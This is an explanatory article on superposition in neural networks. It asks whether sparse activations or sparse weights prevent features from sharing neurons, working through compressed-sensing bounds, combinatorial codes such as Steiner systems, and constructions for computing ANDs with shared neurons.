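# Can neural networks with sparse neurons or weights still compute in superposition?

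## What superposition is, and the different things "sparse" can mean

Superposition means that a neural network layer represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, by having the properties share neurons. It is one of the main explanations for why many individual neurons in a language model respond to so many unrelated things that nobody can say what they are for. This makes mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms a trained network has learned, more difficult. Several research groups have therefore trained networks with enforced sparsity, allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time or only a few connections between neurons, in the hope that each neuron would then do one job. How well this works is unsettled. A constraint that prevents one way of sharing neurons may still allow others, and what is true of storing information in shared neurons may not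 be true of computing with them.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. Most of the theory uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active, or "fires", when its activation is nonzero.

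A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output back to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Their first set of weights computes neuron activations from the residual stream, and their second set turns those activations into the layer's output. Each MLP neuron therefore has a pattern that makes it fire and a vector that it adds to the stream when it does.

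*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how the coordinates of the residual stream differ from neurons, although they look similar. Someone could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads it, and the network would be the same but with completely different coordinates. This doesn't work in an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. That gives the network an incentive to align its representations with single neurons, but doesn't force it to. Describing a layer in the neuron basis means describing it by the values of its individual neurons. The alternative is to use directions that combine several neurons.

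### Features that share a space

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current token being inside a quoted string. No definition satisfies everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used the term for a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network, and they acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

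The usual assumption is that each feature has a direction. Write $f_i$ for how strongly feature $i$ is present and $w_i$ for its direction. The layer's activation vector is then the sum

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i.$$

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading off one feature picks up others. If all the directions have length one, measuring $h$ along $w_i$ gives

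$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,\langle w_i, w_j\rangle.$$

The second term is the interference. It vanishes when the overlapping features are absent, so superposition works best for features that are rarely present. Each overlap can also be small, because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions.

Overlap alone is weak evidence of superposition, since a network's features could overlap so much that nothing could tell them apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) therefore defines superposition by two conditions, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) adopts for its survey of the field. The first is that every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other. The second is that a single decoder, a function that estimates every feature from $h$, must recover each feature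 to within a fixed tolerance. The measure of recovery is $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one number to keep them in. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently of the other, and each is present with probability $p$. Give the first the direction $+1$ and the second the direction $-1$, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Now read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$:

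| Present | Probability | $h$ | First readout | Second readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | $p(1-p)$ | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| second only | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | $p^2$ | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The readout fails only when both features occur together and cancel, so the expected squared error for each feature is $p^2$. Each feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, which gives $R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$. This is about 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, and it approaches 1 as the features get rarer.

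A linear readout does much worse. The best linear guess at the first feature is $p + h/2$. For rare features, this is too low by almost one half whenever exactly one of the two is present. It gives about 0.5 instead of 1 if the first is present, and about −0.5 instead of 0 if the second is. Half of the variance stays unexplained, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, conclude that a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to test whether a layer represents some property) can score badly on a feature that the layer holds almost perfectly. This matters for any attempt to show that a sparse network has no superposition.

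Training can arrive at this arrangement because sharing reduces the error when $p$ is small. Storing the first feature exactly and always reporting the second as absent gives a total expected error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the shared version. At $p = 0.01$, sharing has a fiftieth of the error.

With more features, collisions are less obvious. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), so no decoder can tell them apart. If colours can mix at most two of the three, each point represents only one colour. The number of features a layer can store this way depends on how many are present at once, the decoder and how much error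 is acceptable.

### The toy models of 2022

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to early work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings, the vectors that represent words or other inputs. Interpretability researchers later used the idea to explain puzzling neurons in vision models. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration, a network that clearly used superposition.

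They generated artificial inputs from known features of differing importance and varied how often each feature was absent. The network compressed these inputs through a narrow layer and reconstructed them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always present, the trained network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs like the $+1$ and $-1$ above. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

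Representing a feature reduces a network's error on that feature but adds error through interference with others. In the linear network, an overlap adds its square to the error, whatever its sign, and representing extra features never reduces the error enough to make up for this. With a ReLU at the output and only one feature present, a negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero. A slightly negative bias also prevents error from small positive overlaps. The remaining interference comes from features that occur together, which happens less often as features become rarer.

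All of this concerns storing features, which is easier than computing with them. A useful network also has to produce new features from old ones, such as "inside a quoted string *and* at the end of the line". Computation in superposition means doing this with neurons that several features share. Shi and colleagues point out that a code that preserves its inputs does not by itself compute any such combination. A layer that computes has to limit interference in its outputs as well as its inputs. The 2022 experiments included one small example, a network trained to compute the absolute values of its inputs.

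### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in a vision network that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature.

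If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. People often treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition, but they can also occur without it. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature, and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and rotating them back recovers everything. The layer still represents only two features in two dimensions. Training can also leave neurons polysemantic when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

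So a list of what each neuron responds to cannot settle whether a layer uses superposition. That requires knowing the feature directions, which researchers have to estimate in a real network. A sparse autoencoder is a second, usually much wider network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons. A transcoder is built similarly but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation, while the autoencoder only re-describes its activations. Finding interpretable directions with either tool is not conclusive evidence of superposition, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, such methods can also recover interpretable features where there is none.

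### Four things called sparse

In the theory above, superposition requires *feature sparsity*, which means that any one input contains only a few of the features a network might represent. This is a property of the data. For example, most sentences do not mention Martin Luther King, and Elhage and colleagues guessed that language models know about people who come up less than once in a million tokens. People who build sparse networks instead make the neurons or weights sparse.

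*Activation sparsity* means that only a few neurons are nonzero on a given input. The most direct way to get it is a TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies this rule right after the ReLU in each MLP layer, so the layer's output is a sum of at most $K$ vectors, one for each neuron that remains nonzero. Activation sparsity and feature sparsity can differ. A single feature spread over a hundred neurons makes all hundred fire, so sparse features can produce dense activity. Two active neurons may also together represent something that neither represents alone.

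*Weight sparsity* means that only a small fraction of a network's connections are nonzero. The number of nonzero weights is called L0. In the sparsest models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Weight sparsity doesn't limit how often a neuron fires, since a neuron with three incoming connections can still be active on half of all inputs. The paper's models also have a mild activation constraint, with one activation in four nonzero, so their effects could come from either kind of sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models are also commonly called "sparse" because they switch on only some blocks of the network for each token, but nearly all their weights are nonzero.

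The last kind, *circuit sparsity*, is something researchers find rather than impose. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, and it is sparse if that subset is small. The standard way to look for one is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Small circuits turn up even in networks that nobody made sparse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control how an ordinary language model matches verbs to their subjects. The neurons in a small circuit may also take part in other behaviours. If a layer of a thousand neurons carries out two hundred behaviours using ten neurons each, some neurons must belong to more than one circuit.

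### What sparse training is supposed to achieve

Elhage and colleagues listed "models without superposition" as one way to solve the problem. In their toy networks, penalizing the size of the activations easily removed superposition but increased the error. They also gave a reason to think this increase might be avoidable. Superposition is useful when neurons are scarce. If a network spent computation only on active neurons, it could split a shared neuron into several dedicated ones without using more computation, and sharing would lose most of its benefit. They thought this picture was probably too optimistic, but it explains why the later projects combine sparsity with a great many neurons.

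The hope for activation sparsity, which Korznikov and colleagues state without qualification, is that "each neuron must specialise" when the layer is wide and $K$ is small. With weight sparsity, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. This makes it hard to spread a concept across many neurons, so Gao and colleagues expect training to use no more neurons per concept than it needs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the public account of the same work, describes the project's central bet as using many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

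Sparsity may not force neurons to specialise, because features could still share small groups of neurons. In one of the 2022 toy experiments, with ten features and five neurons, the networks trained on the rarest features gave each feature one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. No neuron was specialised, though each feature involved only two. Gao and colleagues saw a milder version in their models, where concepts in the harder tasks were still spread across several units that also did other work. They acknowledge that a little superposition across small groups may be advantageous.

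Features could also share neurons through activations too small to notice. A TopK rule prevents this for the neurons it cuts off, since it sets their activations to exactly zero. Gentler methods only shrink the activations, and a later step in the network can scale them up again.

Gao and colleagues limit what each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, but they put no direct limit on the stream itself, and it has no special coordinates for features to align with. Sparse models also usually have wider MLP layers, which adds to the pressure towards superposition in the stream. Once a layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, the vectors those neurons write cannot all be at right angles, however specialised each neuron is. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* similarly argues that even with a perfect list of features, each one would still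 reach the next layer through the same narrow stream, so unrelated features can end up with strong effective connections between them.

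## How many features a few active neurons can store

Mathematicians have worked out how far a list of numbers can be compressed when most of them are zero. Their results limit how many features a layer can store and how many of those can be present at once. These results assume nothing about how many neurons are active, and restricting that number changes those limits considerably.

### Compressed sensing

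If a layer of $m$ neurons has to represent $d$ features, with $d$ much larger than $m$, its activations are $h = Wf$, where $f$ is the list of feature values and the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Recovering $f$ from $h$ and $W$ means solving $m$ equations for $d$ unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. Compressed sensing, a set of signal processing methods that took shape around 2006, makes recovery possible by assuming that at most $k$ entries of $f$ are nonzero. Each neuron here plays the role of one measurement in the original applications, such as a reading from a camera.

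Recovery is impossible if two different lists with $k$ nonzero entries give the same $h$. Their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $W$ would turn it into zero. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring that $W$ roughly preserve the length of every vector $x$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries:

$$(1-\delta)\,\|x\| \;\le\; \|Wx\| \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|x\|.$$

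$W$ then maps different feature lists to points fairly far apart, so a little noise in $h$ causes limited error. If $\delta$ is small enough, a decoder called basis pursuit recovers $f$ exactly. Of all the lists that $W$ maps to $h$, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

Random matrices have this property with high probability once

$$m = O\big(k \log(d/k)\big),$$

where $O$ means "at most this, up to a constant factor". The logarithm comes from counting. There are roughly $(d/k)^k$ ways to choose which $k$ features are present, and a random matrix fails on any one choice with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $m$. To succeed on all of them together, $m$ has to grow like the logarithm of their number. So the width grows in proportion to the number of features present at once, but only logarithmically with the number of features there are to choose from.

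### What one weighted sum can read

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every input, but a neuron in the next layer has one fixed set of weights for all inputs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much width is needed under this restriction. They require one fixed weighted sum per feature to recover its value to within $\epsilon$, for every combination of up to $k$ present features. A width of $O(k^2\log d)$ is enough, and no arrangement of directions can do it with less than about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{d}{k}$ (both up to constants that depend on $\epsilon$). The number of features can still be exponential in the width, but the width must grow almost quadratically with $k$, while basis pursuit needs only linear growth.

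The upper bound comes from random directions. Each feature gets a direction whose entries are $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, chosen by coin flips. With $m$ of order $\log d/\mu^2$, every pair of directions probably overlaps by less than $\mu$. Up to $k$ present features then add an error of less than $k\mu$ to any reading. Setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ keeps that error below $\epsilon$, so $m$ of order $k^2 \log d/\epsilon^2$ is enough.

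The lower bound is harder to prove. The proof uses a $d \times d$ table in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how strongly feature $j$ shows up in the reading of feature $i$. The diagonal entries should be close to one and the rest close to zero. But all the information passes through $m$ neurons, so the table has rank at most $m$. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every large enough subset of the features, then use a result from graph theory to find a single feature whose reading picks up at least $2k$ others, each by more than $\epsilon/k$. At least $k$ of these errors have the same sign, so the reading is off by more than $\epsilon$ on an input with exactly those $k$ features.

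The ReLU in the next layer doesn't help with the growth in $k$, although it helped with the two features in one dimension. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are only present or absent, when the readout only has to be above a threshold if the feature is present and below it otherwise. A bias and a ReLU can do no better than such a threshold.

Any set of directions is also subject to the Welch bound, which concerns only their overlaps. If $d$ directions of length one share $m$ dimensions, the size $\mu$ of their largest overlap satisfies

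$$\mu^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d/m - 1}{d - 1}.$$

The bound follows from the table of all overlaps, $W^\top W$, which has ones on its diagonal and at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to $d$, so their squares add up to at least $d^2/m$. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared overlaps. The diagonal contributes $d$ to this sum, and spreading the remainder over the $d(d-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives the bound. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other meet it exactly, with overlaps of size one half. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that only sets like this one, called equiangular tight frames, meet the bound. Their directions are evenly spread, and every pair overlaps by the same amount.

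When there are many more features than neurons, the largest overlap is at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.011 for 8,192 neurons. If every overlap were that small, 45 present features could change a reading by at most one half. Shi and colleagues caution that this limits what can be proved from overlaps alone, and a better decoder can still handle more features.

### Typical inputs need less width

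The quadratic requirement comes from guaranteeing accuracy for every combination of features, including the one in which all the errors add up. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes a set of present features, draws all directions at random, and asks how likely any reading is to be off by more than $\epsilon$. He finds that $m = O(k \log d)$ dimensions are enough for $d$ features with an ordinary linear readout. His paper swaps these letters, using $d$ for the number of dimensions and $m$ for the number of features.

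With a million features, eight of them present, an allowed error of one half and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 1,200 dimensions for a 1% chance of failure on any given set of features. The random-sign construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 16,500 dimensions for a 99% chance that the same directions work for all sets. With 1,200 dimensions, a typical random choice of directions still fails on a small fraction of feature combinations. Whether those failures matter depends on which combinations occur in the data, since real features don't occur independently.

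Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap for a ReLU readout that only has to determine which features are present. With well-chosen directions, the readout works for up to about $\sqrt{m}$ present features in the worst case, and up to about $m/\log d$ when the present features are random.

### Sparse features do not mean sparse neurons

In all of these results, the sparse list is $f$, the list of features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *From superposition to sparse codes*, which applies compressed sensing to neural networks. Their sparse vector has an entry for every concept that might occur in an image, so a 1 in position 42 could stand for an elephant, and the neurons hold a compressed mixture of these entries. The theory doesn't require the mixture to be sparse, and it usually isn't. With the random-sign directions above, a single present feature makes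 every neuron in the layer nonzero, so a TopK rule that kept only eight of them would destroy the code.

To keep most neurons inactive, each feature direction must be mostly zeros. *Combining geometry and combinatorics*, by Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues (2008), showed that compressed sensing works with such directions. They used matrices of zeros and ones with only $O(\log(d/k))$ ones in each column, and basis pursuit still succeeds at the usual width of $O(k\log(d/k))$. In their simulations with 200 features and eight ones per column, recovery was about as good as theory predicts for dense random matrices.

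They work because the groups of neurons barely overlap. If each feature writes to $t$ neurons, then any set of $j \le k$ features must reach at least $(1-\epsilon)tj$ different neurons, out of a possible $tj$. The matrix then approximately preserves the sum of the absolute values in a sparse vector, which is enough for basis pursuit. Preserving ordinary length, as in the restricted isometry property above, is harder. *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps* (2012) proves that, at the smallest possible width, each column must then have on the order of $k\log(d/k)$ nonzero entries, so a single feature would involve a constant fraction of the layer.

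Even the sparse version doesn't make the layer's activity sparse. At the smallest width, the layer has only a constant multiple of $tk$ neurons, and the $k$ present features activate nearly $tk$ of them. These features use few neurons each, but together they activate a constant fraction of the layer, however large it is.

A wider layer can reduce this fraction. Indyk and Razenshteyn (2013), in *On Model-Based RIP-1 Matrices*, give the exchange rate for matrices of this kind. If no feature writes to more than $t$ neurons, then for some constant $c$

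$$t\,\log\frac{m}{tk} \;\ge\; c\,\log\frac{d}{k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \;\ge\; tk\left(\frac{d}{k}\right)^{c/t}.$$

Since $k$ features activate at most $tk$ neurons, $m/(tk)$ is roughly the ratio of the layer's width to its number of active neurons. If $t$ grows with $\log(d/k)$, the last factor stays constant, and the layer can be narrow with a large fraction of its neurons active. If $t$ stays at three or four, the width has to grow as a power of the number of features. Capacity is therefore no longer exponential under strong activation sparsity, but it can still grow as a power of $m$, which can be far more than $m$.

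### Twelve features on nine neurons

A small code shows how this works with a readout that one neuron could perform. Number nine neurons and place them in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each feature activates the three neurons on one line. The three rows and three columns give six features. The diagonals give six more if they wrap around the edges of the grid: 1-5-9, 2-6-7 and 3-4-8 in one direction, and 3-5-7, 1-6-8 and 2-4-9 in the other. That makes 12 features on nine neurons. Every neuron lies on four lines, so all nine are polysemantic.

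Any two of these lines share at most one neuron. The readout counts how many of a feature's three neurons are active and reports the feature as present if the count reaches three. Suppose the top row and the left column are present, so that neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 fire. Both of those features have a count of three. The absent feature 2-4-9 has a count of two, one neuron from the row and one from the column, and no absent feature can have a higher count. The readout is therefore exact for every pair of features, as well as for single features and for none.

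The readout can fail when three features are present. If all three rows are present, all nine neurons fire and the readout reports all 12 features. No decoder could fix this, because the three columns together produce exactly the same activity. Of the 220 ways to choose three features, 72 give a correct reading and 148 make the readout report at least one absent feature.

When lines are written as directions of length one, two that cross have an overlap of 1/3. The Welch bound would permit an overlap as low as 0.17 for 12 directions in nine dimensions, so this code's overlap is almost twice the bound. The overlap has to be larger because directions with only three nonzero entries, all positive, cannot cancel each other's interference the way directions with mixed signs can.

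### Millions of features on 8,188 neurons

The grid is an example of a Steiner system, a collection of equal-sized blocks of points in which every pair of points lies in exactly one block, so two blocks share at most one point. Systems with blocks of four exist whenever the number of points leaves a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 12, as 8,188 does. This is close to the 8,192 neurons per layer in the TopK transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, which keeps eight of them active.

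The 8,188 neurons form 33,517,578 pairs, and each block of four neurons uses up six pairs, so there are 5,586,263 blocks. With one feature per block, the layer stores about 682 times as many features as it has neurons, and each neuron takes part in 2,729 features. Two present features activate at most eight neurons, so a TopK rule with $K = 8$ keeps them all. An absent feature has at most two of its four neurons active, so a threshold of three active neurons identifies any two present features exactly, even if a present feature loses one neuron.

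Activation sparsity this strong doesn't prevent superposition. Eight neurons out of 8,192 can be active in about $5\times10^{26}$ combinations, so distinct states are plentiful. Whether features can share neurons depends on how well the readout separates them.

Codes like this predate compressed sensing. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples to find army recruits with syphilis without testing each one separately. The task is to choose the pools so that the positive ones identify the infected people. In a network, features correspond to people, neurons to pools, and active neurons to positive tests. Kautz and Singleton introduced the combinatorial solutions, called superimposed codes, in 1964. *Lectures on Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) describes them as families of sets in which no set is covered by the union of $s$ others. The threshold readout requires exactly this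 property. From here on, $s$ is the number of present features, as distinct from the $K$ of the TopK rule.

*Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (Inan, Kairouz and Ozgur, 2017) studies group testing when each person can take part in only a few tests, for instance because blood samples are small. This corresponds to features that may use only a few neurons. The paper adapts a construction by Kautz and Singleton that is easy to write down. It splits the neurons into $b$ equal groups and assigns each feature one neuron from each group, so that any two features share at most one neuron. With groups of size $q$, where $q$ is a prime power and at least $b$, there are $q^2$ such features. Four groups of 2,048 neurons give 4,194,304 features, slightly fewer than the Steiner system.

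### The price in active neurons

Blocks of three were enough for two present features. In general, storing more features than neurons when $s$ features are present requires blocks of at least $s+1$ neurons. Suppose a feature has a block of $s$ neurons or fewer, and each of these neurons also belongs to some other feature. For every neuron in the block, pick one of those other features. This gives at most $s$ features, and when they are present, the whole block is active and the readout reports a feature that isn't there. Preventing this error requires either a larger block or a neuron that no other feature uses. But if every feature had a neuron to itself, there could be no more features than neurons. Inan and colleagues credit the result to D'yachkov and Rykov, who showed that with at most $s$ tests per item, no scheme needs fewer tests than testing each item separately.

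When $s$ features are present and their blocks don't touch, they activate at least $s(s+1)$ neurons. A TopK rule therefore has to satisfy

$$s(s+1) \le K.$$

With $K = 8$, at most two features fit, since three would need 12 neurons. A layer that gives each feature its own neuron can represent eight at once under the same rule. Sharing neurons increases the number of features the layer can represent in total, but cuts the number that can be present together from $K$ to roughly $\sqrt{K}$.

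The group construction shows how this works out for a layer of 8,192 neurons:

| Neurons per feature | Features that can be present together | Most neurons active | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 4,194,304 |
| 8 | 7 | 56 | 1,048,576 |
| 16 | 15 | 240 | 262,144 |
| 32 | 31 | 992 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 63 | 4,032 | 16,384 |

In the last row, the layer stores only two features per neuron, and up to half of its neurons are active. A dedicated code would activate 63 neurons. Inputs that contain many features at once therefore push a layer with a small $K$ towards using one neuron per feature. Ordinary text presumably has more than two features worth representing at each token.

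A slightly larger $K$ can greatly increase the number of features stored. Blocks of five neurons that share at most two with each other are still safe when two features are present, because those two features cover at most four of the five neurons in any other block. Inan and colleagues' construction then allows as many features as the cube of the group size, instead of its square. Five groups of 1,637 neurons would store about 4.4 billion features, with at most ten neurons active.

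Weight sparsity restricts storage in these codes much more tightly when it limits the connections per neuron than when it limits the total number of connections. In the 8,188-neuron code, only about one in two thousand of the possible connections between features and neurons is nonzero, which is sparser than the weights of any model that Gao and colleagues trained. But every neuron needs 2,729 connections. If each neuron can take part in at most $r$ features, counting connections shows that a code with more features than neurons can store at most $rm/(s+1)$ features. With 30 connections per neuron and two present features, this is ten features per neuron, which still leaves room for some sharing. In a transformer, the connections run to coordinates of the residual stream, which may be mixtures of features, so the count is only a rough guide.

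### Ways around the limit

The limit of $s(s+1)$ assumes a threshold readout and a guarantee for every combination of features. Relaxing either one lets more features through.

A decoder that considers all the active neurons together can work with smaller blocks. For example, ten neurons can represent 15 features if each feature is assigned a pair of neurons and the pairs form the edges of the Petersen graph, which has no loops of three or four edges. When two features are present, the set of active neurons always determines which two they are. A threshold fails here because an absent feature can have both its neurons active. This is a small example of the gap between basis pursuit and one weighted sum, and a single neuron in the next layer could not use the better decoder.

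The strictness of the guarantee matters more. *Sparsification of Matrices and Compressed Sensing* (2015) notes that much sparser matrices are useful if each sparse vector only has to be recovered with high probability. The same is true when features are read out with thresholds. Suppose 8,192 neurons store 81,920 features, each on a random pair of neurons, and four random features are present. Eight neurons fire and form 28 pairs. Four of these belong to the present features, and each of the other 24 has a chance of about 0.0024 of belonging to an absent one, so the readout is wrong on about 6% of inputs. The strict limit would require 20 active neurons for four features, but here eight are enough, even with ten times as many features as neurons. This may be a good trade-off for a network that can tolerate occasional errors, particularly if training assigns the pairs so that features that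 often occur together don't produce false readings.

Only $K = 1$ rules out these codes. With one active neuron there are no blocks, so each feature needs its own neuron, unless two features share one that fires weakly for the first and strongly for the second. Even then, the layer could never represent both at once.

None of this is evidence that training finds such codes. Elhage and colleagues did train toy networks that found the simplest one, which places ten features on the ten pairs of five neurons and works when a single feature is present. A Steiner system on thousands of neurons is a far more delicate arrangement. Even when the directions are suitable, the network also has to read them properly. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) notes that Garg and colleagues' result guarantees that a good linear decoder exists, but not that the next layer applies it. The paper therefore models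 the network's own decoding as a distorted version of the ideal one.

A threshold readout also needs one reader per feature, and Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many readers as neurons. A layer of 8,192 neurons could not read 5.6 million stored features one by one, so to use them it would have to combine many features in each neuron.

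## How shared neurons compute, and what sparse weights allow

Computing with features is harder than storing them, even for the simplest new feature, the AND of two old ones. The AND is present only when both old features are. A weighted sum can't compute it, because a sum that is zero when neither feature is present and when only one is must also be zero when both are. Computing an AND therefore requires a nonlinearity, and an MLP layer has only one per neuron.

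A single neuron can do the job. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for present and 0 for absent, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is their AND. But $d$ features form $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so a layer that computes every AND this way needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that far fewer neurons are enough if the ANDs share them and only a few features are present at once. They call the task universal AND. Given $d$ features, of which at most $s$ are present, the layer has to make the AND of every pair readable. As with Garg and colleagues, one fixed weighted sum per AND must come within $\epsilon$ of the right answer on every allowed input. (The paper uses $m$ for features and $d$ for neurons. Here $m$ remains the number of neurons.)

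### Averaging over shared neurons

Each neuron in the construction connects to a random subset of the features, with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its activation is the number of present features it connects to, minus one, or zero if that is negative. So it fires when any two or more of its features are present. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging the activations of all the neurons that connect to both features.

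A version with six features and ten neurons is small enough to check by hand. Instead of random subsets, give each neuron one of these triples of features:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4 | 1-2-6 | 1-3-4 | 1-3-5 | 1-5-6 |
| 2-3-5 | 2-3-6 | 2-4-5 | 3-4-6 | 4-5-6 |

Every pair of features appears in exactly two triples, so ten neurons can compute 15 ANDs. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present. Only neurons 1-2-4 and 1-2-6 fire, each with activation 1, so the reading for the pair (1, 2) is 1. Four other pairs, such as (1, 4), have one firing neuron and one silent neuron, so their readings are one half. The remaining ten pairs have readings of zero. A threshold of three quarters gets all 15 ANDs right, whichever two features are present.

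A third feature can break it. When features 1, 2 and 3 are present, neurons 1-2-6 and 2-3-6 both fire. They are the only two neurons that connect to both 2 and 6, so the layer's output indicates that 2 and 6 are present, although 6 is not. Averaging over more neurons per pair fixes this, because such coincidences then make up only a small part of the average.

Take 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and let each neuron connect to each feature with a probability of 10%. Any pair then has about 100 neurons in common. With three features present, the average readings are:

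| Pair | Reading |
|---|---|
| both present | 1.1 |
| one present | 0.2 |
| neither present | 0.03 |

The first reading is slightly above 1 because a tenth of the pair's neurons also connect to the third present feature. If only one member of the pair is present, a neuron fires only if it also connects to one of the other two present features, each with a 10% chance. A threshold of three quarters again separates true from false. Adding up the failure probabilities over every set of three features and every pair shows that a random draw of connections has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing any error. The layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron.

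### How many neurons this takes

For their general proof, Hänni and colleagues use the connection probability $p = \log^2 d/\sqrt{m}$. Each pair then shares about $\log^4 d$ neurons, and the error is of order $\log^4 d/\sqrt{m}$ for a fixed $s$. Keeping it below $\epsilon$ takes a width of

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\log^8 d}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

which grows more slowly than any power of $d$. It is still a very large number in practice. Shi and colleagues work out that $\log_2^8 d$ is about $2.5\times10^{10}$ for a million features. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but an allowed error of 0.1 multiplies it by 100, and the guarantee then asks for more neurons than one per AND.

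The guarantee is loose, though. With a threshold of three quarters, three features present and the same 10% connection probability, the calculation above gives 15,000 neurons for a million features. The theorem shows that shared computation scales well, but it is little help in estimating how many neurons a particular layer needs.

So far each feature has had its own input. In a transformer's residual stream, the features may already be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues therefore first read each feature along its direction, then pass these approximate readings to the same neurons. Each neuron receives a little interference from every feature it connects to, even if that feature is absent. The required width rises to about $\sqrt{d}/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

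*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that storing the inputs takes relatively few dimensions. In its construction, the features stay in superposition along random directions, but each AND has its own threshold unit. When $s$ is much smaller than $d$, the stored vector needs between $2s\log d$ and $16s\log d$ dimensions, depending on the position of the threshold and the kind of reliability required. For eight present features out of a million, the paper's formulas, which are exact only in the limit of large numbers, give between 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions. But this arrangement also needs half a trillion threshold units, and the hard part is replacing them with shared neurons.

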